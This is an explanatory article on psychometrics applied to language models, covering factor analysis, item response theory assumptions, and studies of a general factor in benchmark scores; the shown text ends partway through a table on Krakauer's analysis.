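# Whether psychometric assumptions of general ability and item difficulty hold for language models

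## What do psychometric models assume about test-takers and test items?

Psychometrics is the science of measuring abilities and other psychological traits, mostly from people's answers to tests. School exams, intelligence tests and entry exams for medicine and law all draw on it. Researchers have recently applied the same methods to language models, the AI systems that write text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. Developers compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are large sets of questions or tasks, much like exams. But psychometricians developed their assumptions with human test-takers in mind, and some may suit language models better than others.

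A medical licensing board uses a candidate's answers to a few dozen exam questions to conclude that the candidate can safely treat patients. It treats the score as a sign of how the candidate would have done on all questions of that kind, and treats that in turn as a sign of competence in practice. Both steps assume that candidates have broadly similar minds and have learned the subject in broadly similar ways, which the exam doesn't test. This assumption is why a few questions can represent many others. For example, a student who can work out a safe dose of an unfamiliar drug has almost certainly learned to multiply and to read a label, because people can hardly work out the dose any other way.

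Exam writers also fit questions to the people who will take them. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, test makers write a large bank of candidate questions, try them on samples of human students, and discard those that fail to separate stronger students from weaker ones. The remaining questions are good at sorting humans, but the trials don't test how well they sort anything else.

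The premise of similar learning is doubtful for language models. They train on far more text than a person could read, and that text may include the exam questions themselves, a problem known as data contamination. If it does, a correct answer that would show understanding in a student may show only recall in the model. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, treat as an open question whether a trait measured by a test means the same thing in a language model as in a person. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that benchmark builders have picked medical licensing questions arbitrarily and that a benchmark must capture the real tasks it claims to represent.

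*AI ChatGPT and Licensing Exams* (2023), from the federation of American physical therapy boards (FSBPT), argues that an AI system passing the exam would not undercut the exam's validity for human candidates. That seems right, but the exam's long record with people also lends no support to a language model's score. Any support has to come from language models' own answers and the patterns in them.

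### From a table of answers to a general factor

Psychometric models start from a response matrix, a table with one row per test-taker and one column per item (a single question or task). A cell usually holds 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025), a book-length attempt to apply psychometrics to AI, uses one collection of 172 language models and 217,268 questions and another of 4,416 models and 21,176 questions. Tests for people rarely have more than a few hundred items.

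According to the textbook chapter *Data*, a row in a test of long practical tasks, such as repairing software, is normally a language model together with its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it tools and manages its attempts. An ability estimated from that row therefore partly reflects the scaffold. Which cells are empty can also be related to ability. The table for LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming problems, covers 72 language models and 1,055 problems, but only 88.8 percent of its cells are filled, because testers ran the older models on earlier, shorter versions. The missing entries are therefore mostly in the rows of weaker models.

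The oldest finding about such tables concerns whole tests rather than single items. Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared how 22 pupils at a preparatory school ranked in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and telling close pitches apart. All fifteen correlations among the six measures were positive, meaning that pupils who did well on one measure tended to do well on the others. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlations ranged from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Psychologists now call this pattern the positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and left the nature of that function for later work.

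Many other studies support the result from the twenty-two pupils, which would be weak evidence alone. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes how John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 twentieth-century studies and found positive correlations among the tests in every one, including studies by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor.

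Factor analysis is the standard way to summarise such correlations. In its simplest form, with one factor, it writes each test score as

$$X_j = \lambda_j F + \varepsilon_j$$

$X_j$ is a test-taker's score on test $j$, rescaled so that all tests have the same spread. $F$ is the general factor, a single number for each test-taker. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly test $j$ is linked to the factor, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck. If these specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. Spearman's table comes close to this. A one-factor fit gives classics a loading of about 0.96 and music about 0.65, and their product, 0.62, is very close to the correlation of 0.63 that he observed.

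The square of a test's loading is the share of that test's variance (the spread in its scores) that the factor explains. The average of these squares over all the tests is called the "variance explained". *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, a study of a large British health sample, reports loadings of 0.55, 0.63, 0.53 and −0.79 for four cognitive tests. The last loading is negative because a higher score on that test means slower performance. The squares average 0.40, so the general factor explains 40 percent of the variance.

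The researchers also ran a principal component analysis on the same tests, and the first component accounted for 55 percent of the total variance. The first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, including some that belongs to only one test. Even four uncorrelated tests would give a first component that accounts for 25 percent. Such a percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the method and the number of tests.

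Test batteries given to people typically yield a general factor that accounts for about 40 to 50 percent of the variance in scores. Deary and colleagues put Carroll's figure at around 40 percent, sometimes more, while *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives a range of 40 to 60. The factor summarizes correlations among test scores. Psychologists still dispute whether it arises in people from one underlying capacity, mental processes that many tests happen to share, or skills that strengthen one another.

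*g versus c*, which reviews correlation tables from hundreds of intelligence tests, reports that low, zero and even negative correlations often occur between single items, even among items that otherwise tend to correlate positively. One answer is a much noisier measure than a total over many answers. A few negative correlations between benchmark questions would therefore not, by themselves, show that language models differ from people.

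### The logistic response models

Factor analysis of test scores has nothing to tell about which questions a test-taker gets right. For that, psychometricians use item response theory (IRT), a family of response models, each of them a formula for the chance that a particular test-taker answers a particular item correctly. The simplest is the one-parameter logistic response model, which usually goes by the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

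$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is the cell of the response matrix for test-taker $i$ and item $j$, so the left side is the probability of a correct answer. $\theta_i$ is the test-taker's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. It is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty, 0.73 when ability is one unit higher, and 0.27 when ability is one unit lower. The graph of this probability against ability is an S-shaped curve. Under the Rasch model, every item's curve has the same shape, and the item's difficulty only shifts it left or right.

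The two-parameter response model lets the curves differ in steepness:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

The new symbol $a_j$ is the item's discrimination. With a high value, a small rise in ability carries a test-taker from probable failure to probable success; with a low value the chance creeps up slowly. The three-parameter response model adds a floor for lucky guesses:

$$P(Y_{ij}=1) = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

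The guessing parameter $c_j$ is the probability that a test-taker of very low ability answers item $j$ correctly. It might be about 0.25 for a question with four options. A test-taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty would then have a 0.625 probability of answering correctly, which is 0.25 plus half of the remaining 0.75.

Analysts cannot observe abilities, difficulties or discriminations directly, so they use software to find the values that make the observed response matrix most probable. An item's estimated difficulty therefore depends on who answered it. Estimates based on people's answers may differ from estimates based on language models' answers, and either may differ from the rating an expert gives after reading the question.

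A person may get a question right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, so a 0.7 chance of a correct answer can describe repeated attempts. Truong and Koyejo observe that a language model is often deterministic at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next word, so it gives the same answer each time. For such a model, 0.7 can instead describe the share of items with similar parameters that it would get right, or the share of equally able language models that would get this item right. The equations stay the same, but their interpretation depends more on what "test-takers of equal ability" and "the population of language models" mean. Truong and Koyejo call that population arbitrary because it consists of whatever models researchers have chosen to evaluate.

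### Five assumptions

*Unidimensionality* is the assumption that one ability per test-taker is enough to explain the pattern of answers. It fails when two language models have the same total score but one is strong in reasoning and weak in factual recall and the other is the reverse. A general factor does not establish unidimensionality, because two distinct abilities that correlate with each other will also make all test scores correlate positively, and a factor that explains 40 percent of the variance leaves most of it unexplained. Human tests do not meet the assumption exactly either. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes strictly unidimensional tests as apparently impossible to develop, so in practice it is more useful to ask how far a test departs from the assumption.

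*Monotonicity* means that more ability never lowers the chance of success on an item. A trick question violates this assumption if students who know a little do worse on it than students who know nothing. Analysts often impose monotonicity by requiring every item's discrimination to be positive. The fitted probability of success then rises with ability even for an item that stronger test-takers fail more often. Analysts can find such items only by allowing negative discriminations or looking at the raw answers.

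*Local independence* concerns pairs and groups of items. Among test-takers of the same ability, success on one item should give no information about success on another, so that the chances simply multiply:

$$P(Y_{i1}=1 \text{ and } Y_{i2}=1 \mid \theta_i) = P(Y_{i1}=1 \mid \theta_i)\times P(Y_{i2}=1 \mid \theta_i)$$

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose test-takers at some ability level have a 60 percent chance of answering each of two items correctly. Local independence implies that 36 percent of them get both right. If both items are about the same paragraph, the true figure may be 50 percent, because test-takers who understand the paragraph tend to get both right. A language model trained on a web page containing both items would show the same effect.

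Spearman found something similar among whole school subjects. When he compared two Latin papers with two French ones, what the Latin papers had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what the French papers had in common. He estimated that 26 percent of what each pair shared was specific to that pair. Ignoring such clusters makes a test look more precise than it is, because ten rewordings of one question count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

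*Common item order* is the assumption that items rank from easy to hard in the same order for every test-taker. If item 1 is easier than item 2 for a beginner, it's also easier for an expert. This means that no two items' curves cross. The assumption is about the probability of a correct answer, so an expert may still get the easier item wrong on a given day.

*Measurement invariance* extends the requirement to groups. Ye and colleagues define it as a test measuring the same construct, or intended trait, in the same way in every group. For a single item, this means that test-takers of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whichever group they belong to. Psychometricians call a violation differential item functioning. The groups might be people and language models, or language models from two different developers. For example, language models might answer 90 percent of the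 drug-name questions on a pharmacy exam correctly and people only 60 percent, even though the two groups show equal ability on the rest of the exam. The same score would then mean different things for the two groups.

### How the assumptions come apart

It is easy to run these assumptions together, because in the tidiest possible data they all hold at once. Such data have the form of a Guttman pattern, after the social scientist Louis Guttman. Here it is for four test-takers and four items, with 1 for a right answer:

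| Test-taker | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows rank the test-takers from P to S, and the columns rank the items from 1 to 4. A test-taker's total score determines the whole row. For example, a test-taker with two right answers got items 1 and 2 right. Anyone who passes item 4 has also passed items 1 to 3, which are easier.

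Real answers never match this pattern exactly, and the Rasch model doesn't predict that they will. If two items are one unit apart in difficulty, the model predicts that among test-takers who get exactly one of them right, 73 percent will have passed the easier item and 27 percent the harder one, whatever their ability. Occasionally passing a harder item while failing an easier one is therefore ordinary noise. Such reversals are evidence against a difficulty order shared by all test-takers only if they are more frequent than the model predicts or recur in the same kind of test-taker.

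The Rasch model does imply a common item order. Its curves all have the same shape, so the item with the lower difficulty is the easier one at every level of ability. The two-parameter response model has no such implication. Let item A have discrimination 2 and difficulty 0.5, and let item B have discrimination 0.5 and difficulty 0. The formula gives these chances of success:

| Ability | Item A | Item B | Easier item |
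|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.38 | B |
| 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.58 | neither |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | A |

Item B is much easier than item A for a weak test-taker and much harder for a strong one, with the curves crossing at an ability of about 0.67. Item A has the higher difficulty parameter (0.5 versus 0), but that number only marks the ability at which the chance of success is one half, so it doesn't show which item is easier for a given test-taker. The share of right answers doesn't show this either, because it depends on who took the test. A would look hard if most test-takers were weak and easy if most were strong.

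Only the common item order fails in this example. One ability governs both items, both curves rise, and the answers can be independent at any fixed ability and follow the same formula in every group. Unequal guessing floors can also break the common order, even when discriminations are equal. Suppose two items each have a discrimination of 1, but the first has a difficulty of 1 and a floor of 0.25, while the second has a difficulty of 0 and no floor. The chances of answering them correctly are about 0.26 and 0.05 at ability −3, and about 0.80 and 0.88 at ability 2. A benchmark that mixes multiple-choice and open-ended questions is prone to this problem.

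The other assumptions can also fail on their own. Two near-identical questions violate local independence without changing the difficulty order of the items. Measurement invariance would fail if people and language models had different difficulty orders, even if the order was perfectly consistent within each group. Evidence for one assumption is seldom evidence for the rest, and a response model may fit well overall even when one of them fails.

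Psychometricians disagree about what to do when items don't fit a model. Truong and Koyejo describe a Rasch school that treats equal slopes as a condition of measurement and discards items that violate it, and a wider IRT tradition that keeps the items and adds parameters until the model fits them. Once an analyst has discarded the items that don't fit, the good fit of the rest is no longer evidence that the assumptions hold for the benchmark as people use it.

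### Ranking test-takers and ranking items

People who ask whether IRT "works" for language models often combine two questions, whether test-takers can be ordered by ability and whether items can be ordered by difficulty. Each ordering requires different assumptions.

Ranking test-takers requires weaker assumptions. If items are scored right or wrong, unidimensionality, monotonicity and local independence are enough to ensure that test-takers with higher totals are more able on average, even if the item curves cross. Truong and Koyejo prove that under the Rasch model, the total also contains all the information in the answers about ability, so it doesn't matter which items a test-taker got right. Under the two-parameter response model, the ability estimate depends on which items were answered correctly. On a two-question test made up of items A and B above, someone who gets only A right receives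 an estimated ability of about 1.3, and someone who gets only B right receives about −0.4, although both have a total of one. Plain accuracy discards that difference, which loses precision but may matter little for the ranking on a benchmark with thousands of questions.

A small change to the Guttman pattern can break the order of items without changing the order of test-takers. If R fails item 1 and passes item 4, R still has three right answers, and the four test-takers keep their places. But R now fails the easiest item and passes the three harder ones, which nobody could guess from the total.

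Conversely, items can have the same order of difficulty for every language model while the ranking of the language models changes from item to item. Suppose one language model has a 0.95 chance of answering an easy item correctly and a 0.40 chance on a hard one, while another has chances of 0.80 and 0.60. Both do better on the easy item, but the first language model is better than the second on the easy item and worse on the hard one. Which one scores higher on a benchmark therefore depends on the mix of questions.

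A leaderboard ranks language models by total score, so it gives evidence only about the order of test-takers. A high rank is not evidence that a model able to solve research problems in mathematics can be relied on for school arithmetic, because that claim is about the order of items by difficulty.

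## Do language models' benchmark scores reveal a general factor?

Language models that score well on one text-based benchmark tend to score well on others. Researchers have found this pattern, called a positive manifold, in one sample of 29 language models and another of more than 4,000. Some summarise it with a single general factor and others with several, occasionally from the same scores.

These analyses use average scores on whole benchmarks, or on large sections of them, so each column of the table is a test instead of a single item.

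### The first studies, 2023 and 2024

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The sample included GPT-3 and other now-obsolete models. The average correlation between pairs of tasks was 0.56, although a few pairs had correlations close to zero.

Burnell and colleagues extracted three factors using the Hull method, which balances how well a solution fits against how many factors it needs. A comprehension factor, covering tasks such as summarising articles and answering questions about a passage, explained 33 percent of the variance. A language-modelling factor, covering next-word prediction in ordinary text, explained 31 percent, and a reasoning factor, which included mathematics and pattern puzzles, explained 17 percent. They concluded that the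 capabilities of language models are not monolithic.

Twenty-nine language models are very few for a factor analysis of 27 tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly. The three-factor solution scored 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is best and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, produced nearly the same three groups of tasks. This makes it less likely that the groups are an artifact of the method, but both analyses used the same 29 models.

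The reasoning factor depends heavily on two of the 29 models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which scored 3.1 and 3.6 on a scale where the average is 0. An Anthropic model came next at 1.0, and the other 26 scored between about −0.6 and 0.6. The factor may therefore reflect how OpenAI trained two closely related models more than a division of ability common to language models.

Also in 2023, David Ilić analysed 1,232 language models from a public leaderboard and found that one factor explained 85 percent of the variance in their scores, about twice the figure for humans. However, anyone can slightly adjust an existing model and submit the result, so public leaderboards contain many near copies, which make a sample look larger than it is.

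In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) used results for 3,862 language models from Hugging Face, a website that hosts language models and test results. To remove near duplicates, they used a clustering program, then filtered out models with similar names and the same number of parameters, the adjustable values that a language model learns in training. This left 591 models. Two less strictly filtered samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results, so the findings don't seem to depend on how strictly one defines a copy.

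One study used 12 tests to represent four areas from a theory of human intelligence: reasoning about unfamiliar problems, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. The correlations between models' scores on these tests were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. They averaged 0.73, compared with an average of about 0.45 to 0.50 between cognitive tests in people.

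Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor with four narrower factors below it, one for each area. That model failed because it produced negative variances for parts of the data, which are impossible. They then searched for a better-fitting model and settled on one with a general factor for all 12 tests, a narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and separate links between three pairs of similar tests. The general factor accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. Its highest loading, 0.96, was on a set of algebra, statistics and econometrics questions.

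The final solution fitted the data well, but the researchers had adjusted it to those same data, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. They had also dropped some questions at the start because success on them did not correlate with success on the rest of the test, which removed possible evidence against a common ability.

In *Observational Scaling Laws*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) aimed to predict how language models would do on complex tasks from their scores on standard ones. They applied principal component analysis to 77 models' scores on seven benchmarks. According to Kearns's (2026) Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, the first component accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. It would have accounted for about 14 percent if the benchmarks had been unrelated. The first three components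 together accounted for 96.7 percent, and predictions worked best with all three, so the second and third also carried useful information.

### Omega-hierarchical, and why "achievement"

Ilić and Gignac also report an omega-hierarchical of 0.94. This coefficient concerns the total score on all the tests. It is the share of the variance in that total that comes from the general factor:

$$\omega_h = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_k)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_k)}$$

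Here $k$ is the number of tests, $\lambda_j$ is the loading of test $j$ on the general factor, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance across language models. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. It is usually much higher than the percentage of variance explained, because the general part builds up as scores are added, while the test-specific parts largely cancel out.

If 12 tests each have a loading of 0.65 on a general factor and share nothing else, the factor accounts for only 42 percent of the variance in each test, which is typical of tests for people, but omega-hierarchical is 0.90. A high value means that the total score is a good measure of whatever the tests have in common. A value of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that a language model's abilities are 94 percent alike.

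Ilić and Gignac compare their coefficient of 0.94 with values in the mid to high 0.80s for human intelligence tests. But if every test counts equally, the formula above gives only about 0.87 for their published loadings and correlations. The loadings average 0.81, so the square of their sum is about 94, and the variance of the total score is about 108. Ilić and Gignac don't show how they calculated 0.94, and a different weighting of the tests may explain the difference. So it is unclear from this coefficient whether the general factor is stronger in language models than in people.

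The higher average correlation is better supported, though it has several possible sources. Longer tests are more reliable, which raises correlations, and the median test in this study had about 300 questions, more than a person could answer without tiring. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, lower than 0.73 but still above the human range. The tests were also all verbal or mathematical, not spatial. When people take only verbal tests, the average correlation rises to between 0.55 and 0.60. A sample that mixes very weak and very strong test-takers also produces higher correlations, just as vocabulary and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly in a group of small children and adults.

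Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. In their usage, intelligence involves solving novel problems, while achievement is what a test-taker has learned to do. Gignac had already argued, with Eva Szodorai, that achievement is the better-supported description because the models are trained on vast amounts of text. The paper also discusses IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The psychologist Douglas Detterman objected that IBM had built Watson for that game, and he proposed testing such systems on problems nobody had prepared them for.

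The paper also advises caution because language models often fail to apply a skill in new situations and make mistakes that people of modest ability avoid. Correlations can't settle whether a general factor reflects general ability. For example, pupils from well-funded schools may get better marks in every subject, which would produce a general factor even if the pupils differed only in what they had been taught.

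### A newer sample and more basic tasks

The most recent of these analyses used much harder tests. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, took scores for 156 language models on 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI systems. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming, long documents and following instructions. Some tested practical work, such as operating a computer through typed commands.

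Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those found in random tables of the same size as the real one, supported a single factor that accounted for 75 percent of the variance. Loadings on this factor ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The extraction method was principal axis factoring, which, unlike principal component analysis, counts only variance that the benchmarks share.

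Scores on different benchmarks were still positively correlated (the "positive manifold"), even though both the language models and the tests had changed a great deal since 2023. Benchmarks then mostly asked for short answers, while some newer ones require many steps.

Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that these benchmarks miss more basic abilities, so they adapted three tests that psychologists use with people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker must work out the missing pattern in a grid of nine. In a spatial memory test, they must search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any box needlessly. In a card-sorting test, they must work out the sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes.

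The factor analysis did not include these tests, so the study does not show whether they load on the same factor. Only 10 language models took the tests, and their results were correlated with their average scores on 11 benchmarks, the original 10 and one more. The combined score on the basic tests correlated at 0.86 with the benchmark average, while the score on the image version of Raven's matrices alone correlated at 0.09.

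With 10 test-takers, both correlations are rough estimates. A standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.97 for the first and from about −0.6 to 0.7 for the second, so the image matrices may be nearly unrelated to general capability or fairly closely related to it. The individual results still show how much the ranking can change. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved about 49 percent of the image matrices, compared with 28 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. The human average was 81 percent.

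Scores on the spatial memory test differed even more clearly between text and images. In the easy version presented as text, nine of the 10 models had a perfect score and the tenth scored 0.95. When the same task was presented as pictures, two models scored above 0.9, six scored below 0.05, and two were in between. A general factor found in text-based benchmarks may therefore not cover tasks that depend on seeing.

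### How similar scores can yield one factor or several

Factor analysis can find a factor only if several of the tests share it. Burnell and colleagues included four tasks that measured how well a language model predicts text or judges sentences, and these formed the core of the language-modelling factor. The later studies used tests that require correct answers or completed tasks. Without several tests of plain text prediction, they could not have found this factor even if it exists.

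Tests with different names may also add little variety. In Ilić and Gignac's data, a set of questions on law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with a set on health and medicine. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions. Both mathematics sets were short, but the reliabilities in the paper imply that random error alone would have lowered a perfect correlation only to about 0.80. Kearns points out that tests of a specific ability should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of something else. By that standard, these two sets are weak evidence for a separate ability in elementary mathematics.

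Whether a general factor appears also depends on how the analyst describes the factors. After extracting several factors, analysts usually rotate them, which means describing the same shared variance along different axes, much like turning the grid on a map without moving the towns. Most rotations are designed to make each test load on only one factor, which tends to break up a general factor.

Suppose a benchmark collection has three reading tests and three mathematics tests. Tests in the same subject correlate at 0.72, and tests in different subjects correlate at 0.54. One analyst can describe this as a general factor that explains 54 percent of the variance, plus two narrower factors that explain 9 percent each. Another can describe it as a reading factor and a mathematics factor that explain 36 percent each and correlate at 0.75. Both descriptions reproduce every correlation exactly.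 The second still includes the general factor, as the correlation between the reading and mathematics factors.

Rotation does not fully account for the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found. Their comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning, but language modelling and reasoning correlated at only 0.22. If a single higher factor explained these correlations, it would have to be nearly identical to comprehension. It would also be a weak general factor, accounting for only about 18 percent of the differences between models in language modelling and 26 percent of those in reasoning. But the sample was so small that the true correlation between language modelling and reasoning could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to above 0.5.

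Kearns shows that even the scale of the scores can change the answer. He analysed 4,395 language models on 19 sections of BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of reasoning and language puzzles. All the correlations between sections were positive, with an average of 0.64. Parallel analysis suggested five factors. With ordinary percentage scores, one of the five accounted for 72 percent of the shared variance.

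He then converted each score $B$ to a logistic scale. Apart from constants that don't affect correlations, the conversion is

$$B' = \log\frac{B-c}{1-B}$$

where $c$ is the score expected from guessing. The reason for it is that progress in percentage points slows down near the bottom and top of a test. On a task with two answer options, going from 70 to 75 percent raises the converted score by 0.41, while going from 90 to 95 percent raises it by 0.81. The conversion therefore gives more weight to differences among language models near guessing level or near a perfect score.

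After the conversion, the largest factor accounted for 41 percent of the shared variance and the next for 37 percent. Kearns's preferred version also takes model size into account, and he argues that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for size. But the split was almost the same with size included (41 and 36 percent), so the change of scale was enough to break up the dominant factor.

Kearns allowed his factors to correlate, so a general factor may still lie behind them, as in the reading and mathematics example. His result therefore doesn't prove that there are two separate abilities. He also tested how well his factors could predict scores on a section left out of the analysis. They predicted better than principal components on 12 of the 19 sections, but the average advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

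The percentages in these studies are not all shares of the same quantity:

| Study | Language models | Tests | Method | Share of largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three rotated factors | 33% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor and one narrower factor | 66% of total variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | Principal components | About 80% of total variance |
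| Kearns, percentage scores | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors | 72% of shared variance |
| Kearns, converted scores | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors | 41% of shared variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor | 75% of total variance |

Kearns's 72 percent leaves out the variance specific to each section, so it can't be compared directly with the 66 or 75 percent in other rows. The 33 percent in the first row also doesn't mean that the language models of 2023 had half as much in common as those of 2024. Average correlations are a better guide, because they don't depend on how many factors the analyst extracts or how the analyst rotates them. The three studies that report them found averages of 0.56, 0.73 and 0.64, all higher than the usual average for people.

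### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Some researchers take a single dimension as their starting point and use it to compare language models that have never taken the same tests. This is useful because benchmarks go out of use once the best language models score close to 100 percent, and few people run new systems on old tests. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Ho and colleagues (2025) describe the approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It uses the same S-shaped curve as the two-parameter response model, with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

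$$\text{score}_{mb} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of language model $m$. $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, estimated from language models' scores, and $\alpha_b$ is the steepness of its curve.

The formula can compare language models that took different but overlapping sets of benchmarks. Suppose three benchmarks have a steepness of 1 and difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. An older model scores 73 percent on the easiest and 27 percent on the middle one, which gives it a capability of 1. A newer model scores 73 percent on the middle one and 27 percent on the hardest, which gives it a capability of 3. Although the two models share only the middle benchmark, the formula predicts that the newer one would score 95 percent on the easiest, which it never took.

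This prediction assumes that one capability governs all three benchmarks. If the two harder ones test programming, the easiest tests reading, and the newer system's developer concentrated on programming, the true reading score may be far below 95 percent. The available scores would not reveal the error, because the formula would still assign each language model a single capability. Scores on text-based benchmarks are strongly and positively correlated, so such an index is a reasonable summary of performance on them. It is riskier to use for language models with an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses, and for kinds of task on which few models have been tested.

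### Differences between systems and changes within one

A general factor describes differences across many language models, and even a large one leaves room for uneven abilities within each model. If a factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in every benchmark, two models with the same position on that factor will still differ on any one benchmark. The standard deviation of that difference is about 0.7 times the standard deviation of the benchmark's scores. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a gap of 14 points between two such models would be unremarkable.

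The factor also doesn't show that all skills improve together when a developer changes a single system. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models from versions of GPT-3, mainly to make them better at following instructions. In the data from Burnell and colleagues, the smallest version, ada, had similar scores before and after this training in comprehension (−2.2 and −2.0) and reasoning (about −0.6 and −0.5), but its language-modelling score fell from −0.5 to −4.0. The language-modelling score of the next larger version, babbage, also fell, from −0.1 to −1.7, while its reasoning score stayed the same and its comprehension score rose slightly.

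## What could produce a general factor among language models?

If some language models do better than others on nearly every test, the cause must be a difference between them. Almost all are transformers trained to predict text, but features they share to the same degree can't explain why some score higher. They differ in size, in the amount and kind of text they learn from, in release date, and in how much work their developers put into particular benchmarks. Any of these differences could make unrelated skills correlate. So could a single capacity that many tests draw on, which is what people often take a general factor to be.

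### How progress alone can produce a factor

Suppose a leaderboard lists reading and arithmetic test scores for two generations of language models, with the same number of models in each. Within each generation, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1 point. The later generation averages 4 points higher on both tests.

When an analyst pools the two generations, each generation's average lies 2 points from the overall average. This adds 2² = 4 to the variance of each test, which was 1 within a generation. It also adds 4 to the covariance between the tests, which was 0, because both averages move together. The pooled correlation is therefore

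$$r = \frac{0 + 4}{1 + 4} = 0.8$$

With two tests, the first principal component accounts for $(1+r)/2$ of the variance, which here is 90 percent. Within either generation, the correlation is 0 and the share is 50 percent, the lowest possible with two tests. If the later generation were only 2 points better, the overall correlation would be 0.5 and the share 75 percent.

The pooled correlation is real and useful, because a high reading score suggests that a language model belongs to the later generation and so helps to predict its arithmetic score. But a buyer choosing between two later-generation models cannot use their reading scores to predict which is better at arithmetic. The same calculation applies when the pool mixes large and small models, or models from rich and poor developers.

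### Release date

Release date is a serious candidate for the source of a general factor because newer models tend to be more capable. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, reports a correlation of 0.88 between release date and estimated capability across 757 language models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined how the general factor changed over time. He compiled a table of scores for 39 language models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but only 42 percent of its cells were filled. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare, and all 28 correlations among them were positive, averaging 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs)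 and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance in those models' scores.

Krakauer tested how much of this came from progress over time by fitting a straight line relating each benchmark's scores to release date and keeping only each score's distance from the line. Release date accounted for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in individual benchmarks. After he removed its effect, all ten correlations were still positive, and the first component still accounted for 77 percent of the variance. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would rarely account for more than about 40 percent in a sample of 19 language models. Release date therefore explains only part of this factor. Size may explain some of the rest, but Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of the 39 language models.

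The "fall" in his title comes from a comparison of four periods, using the five benchmarks without GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Language models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

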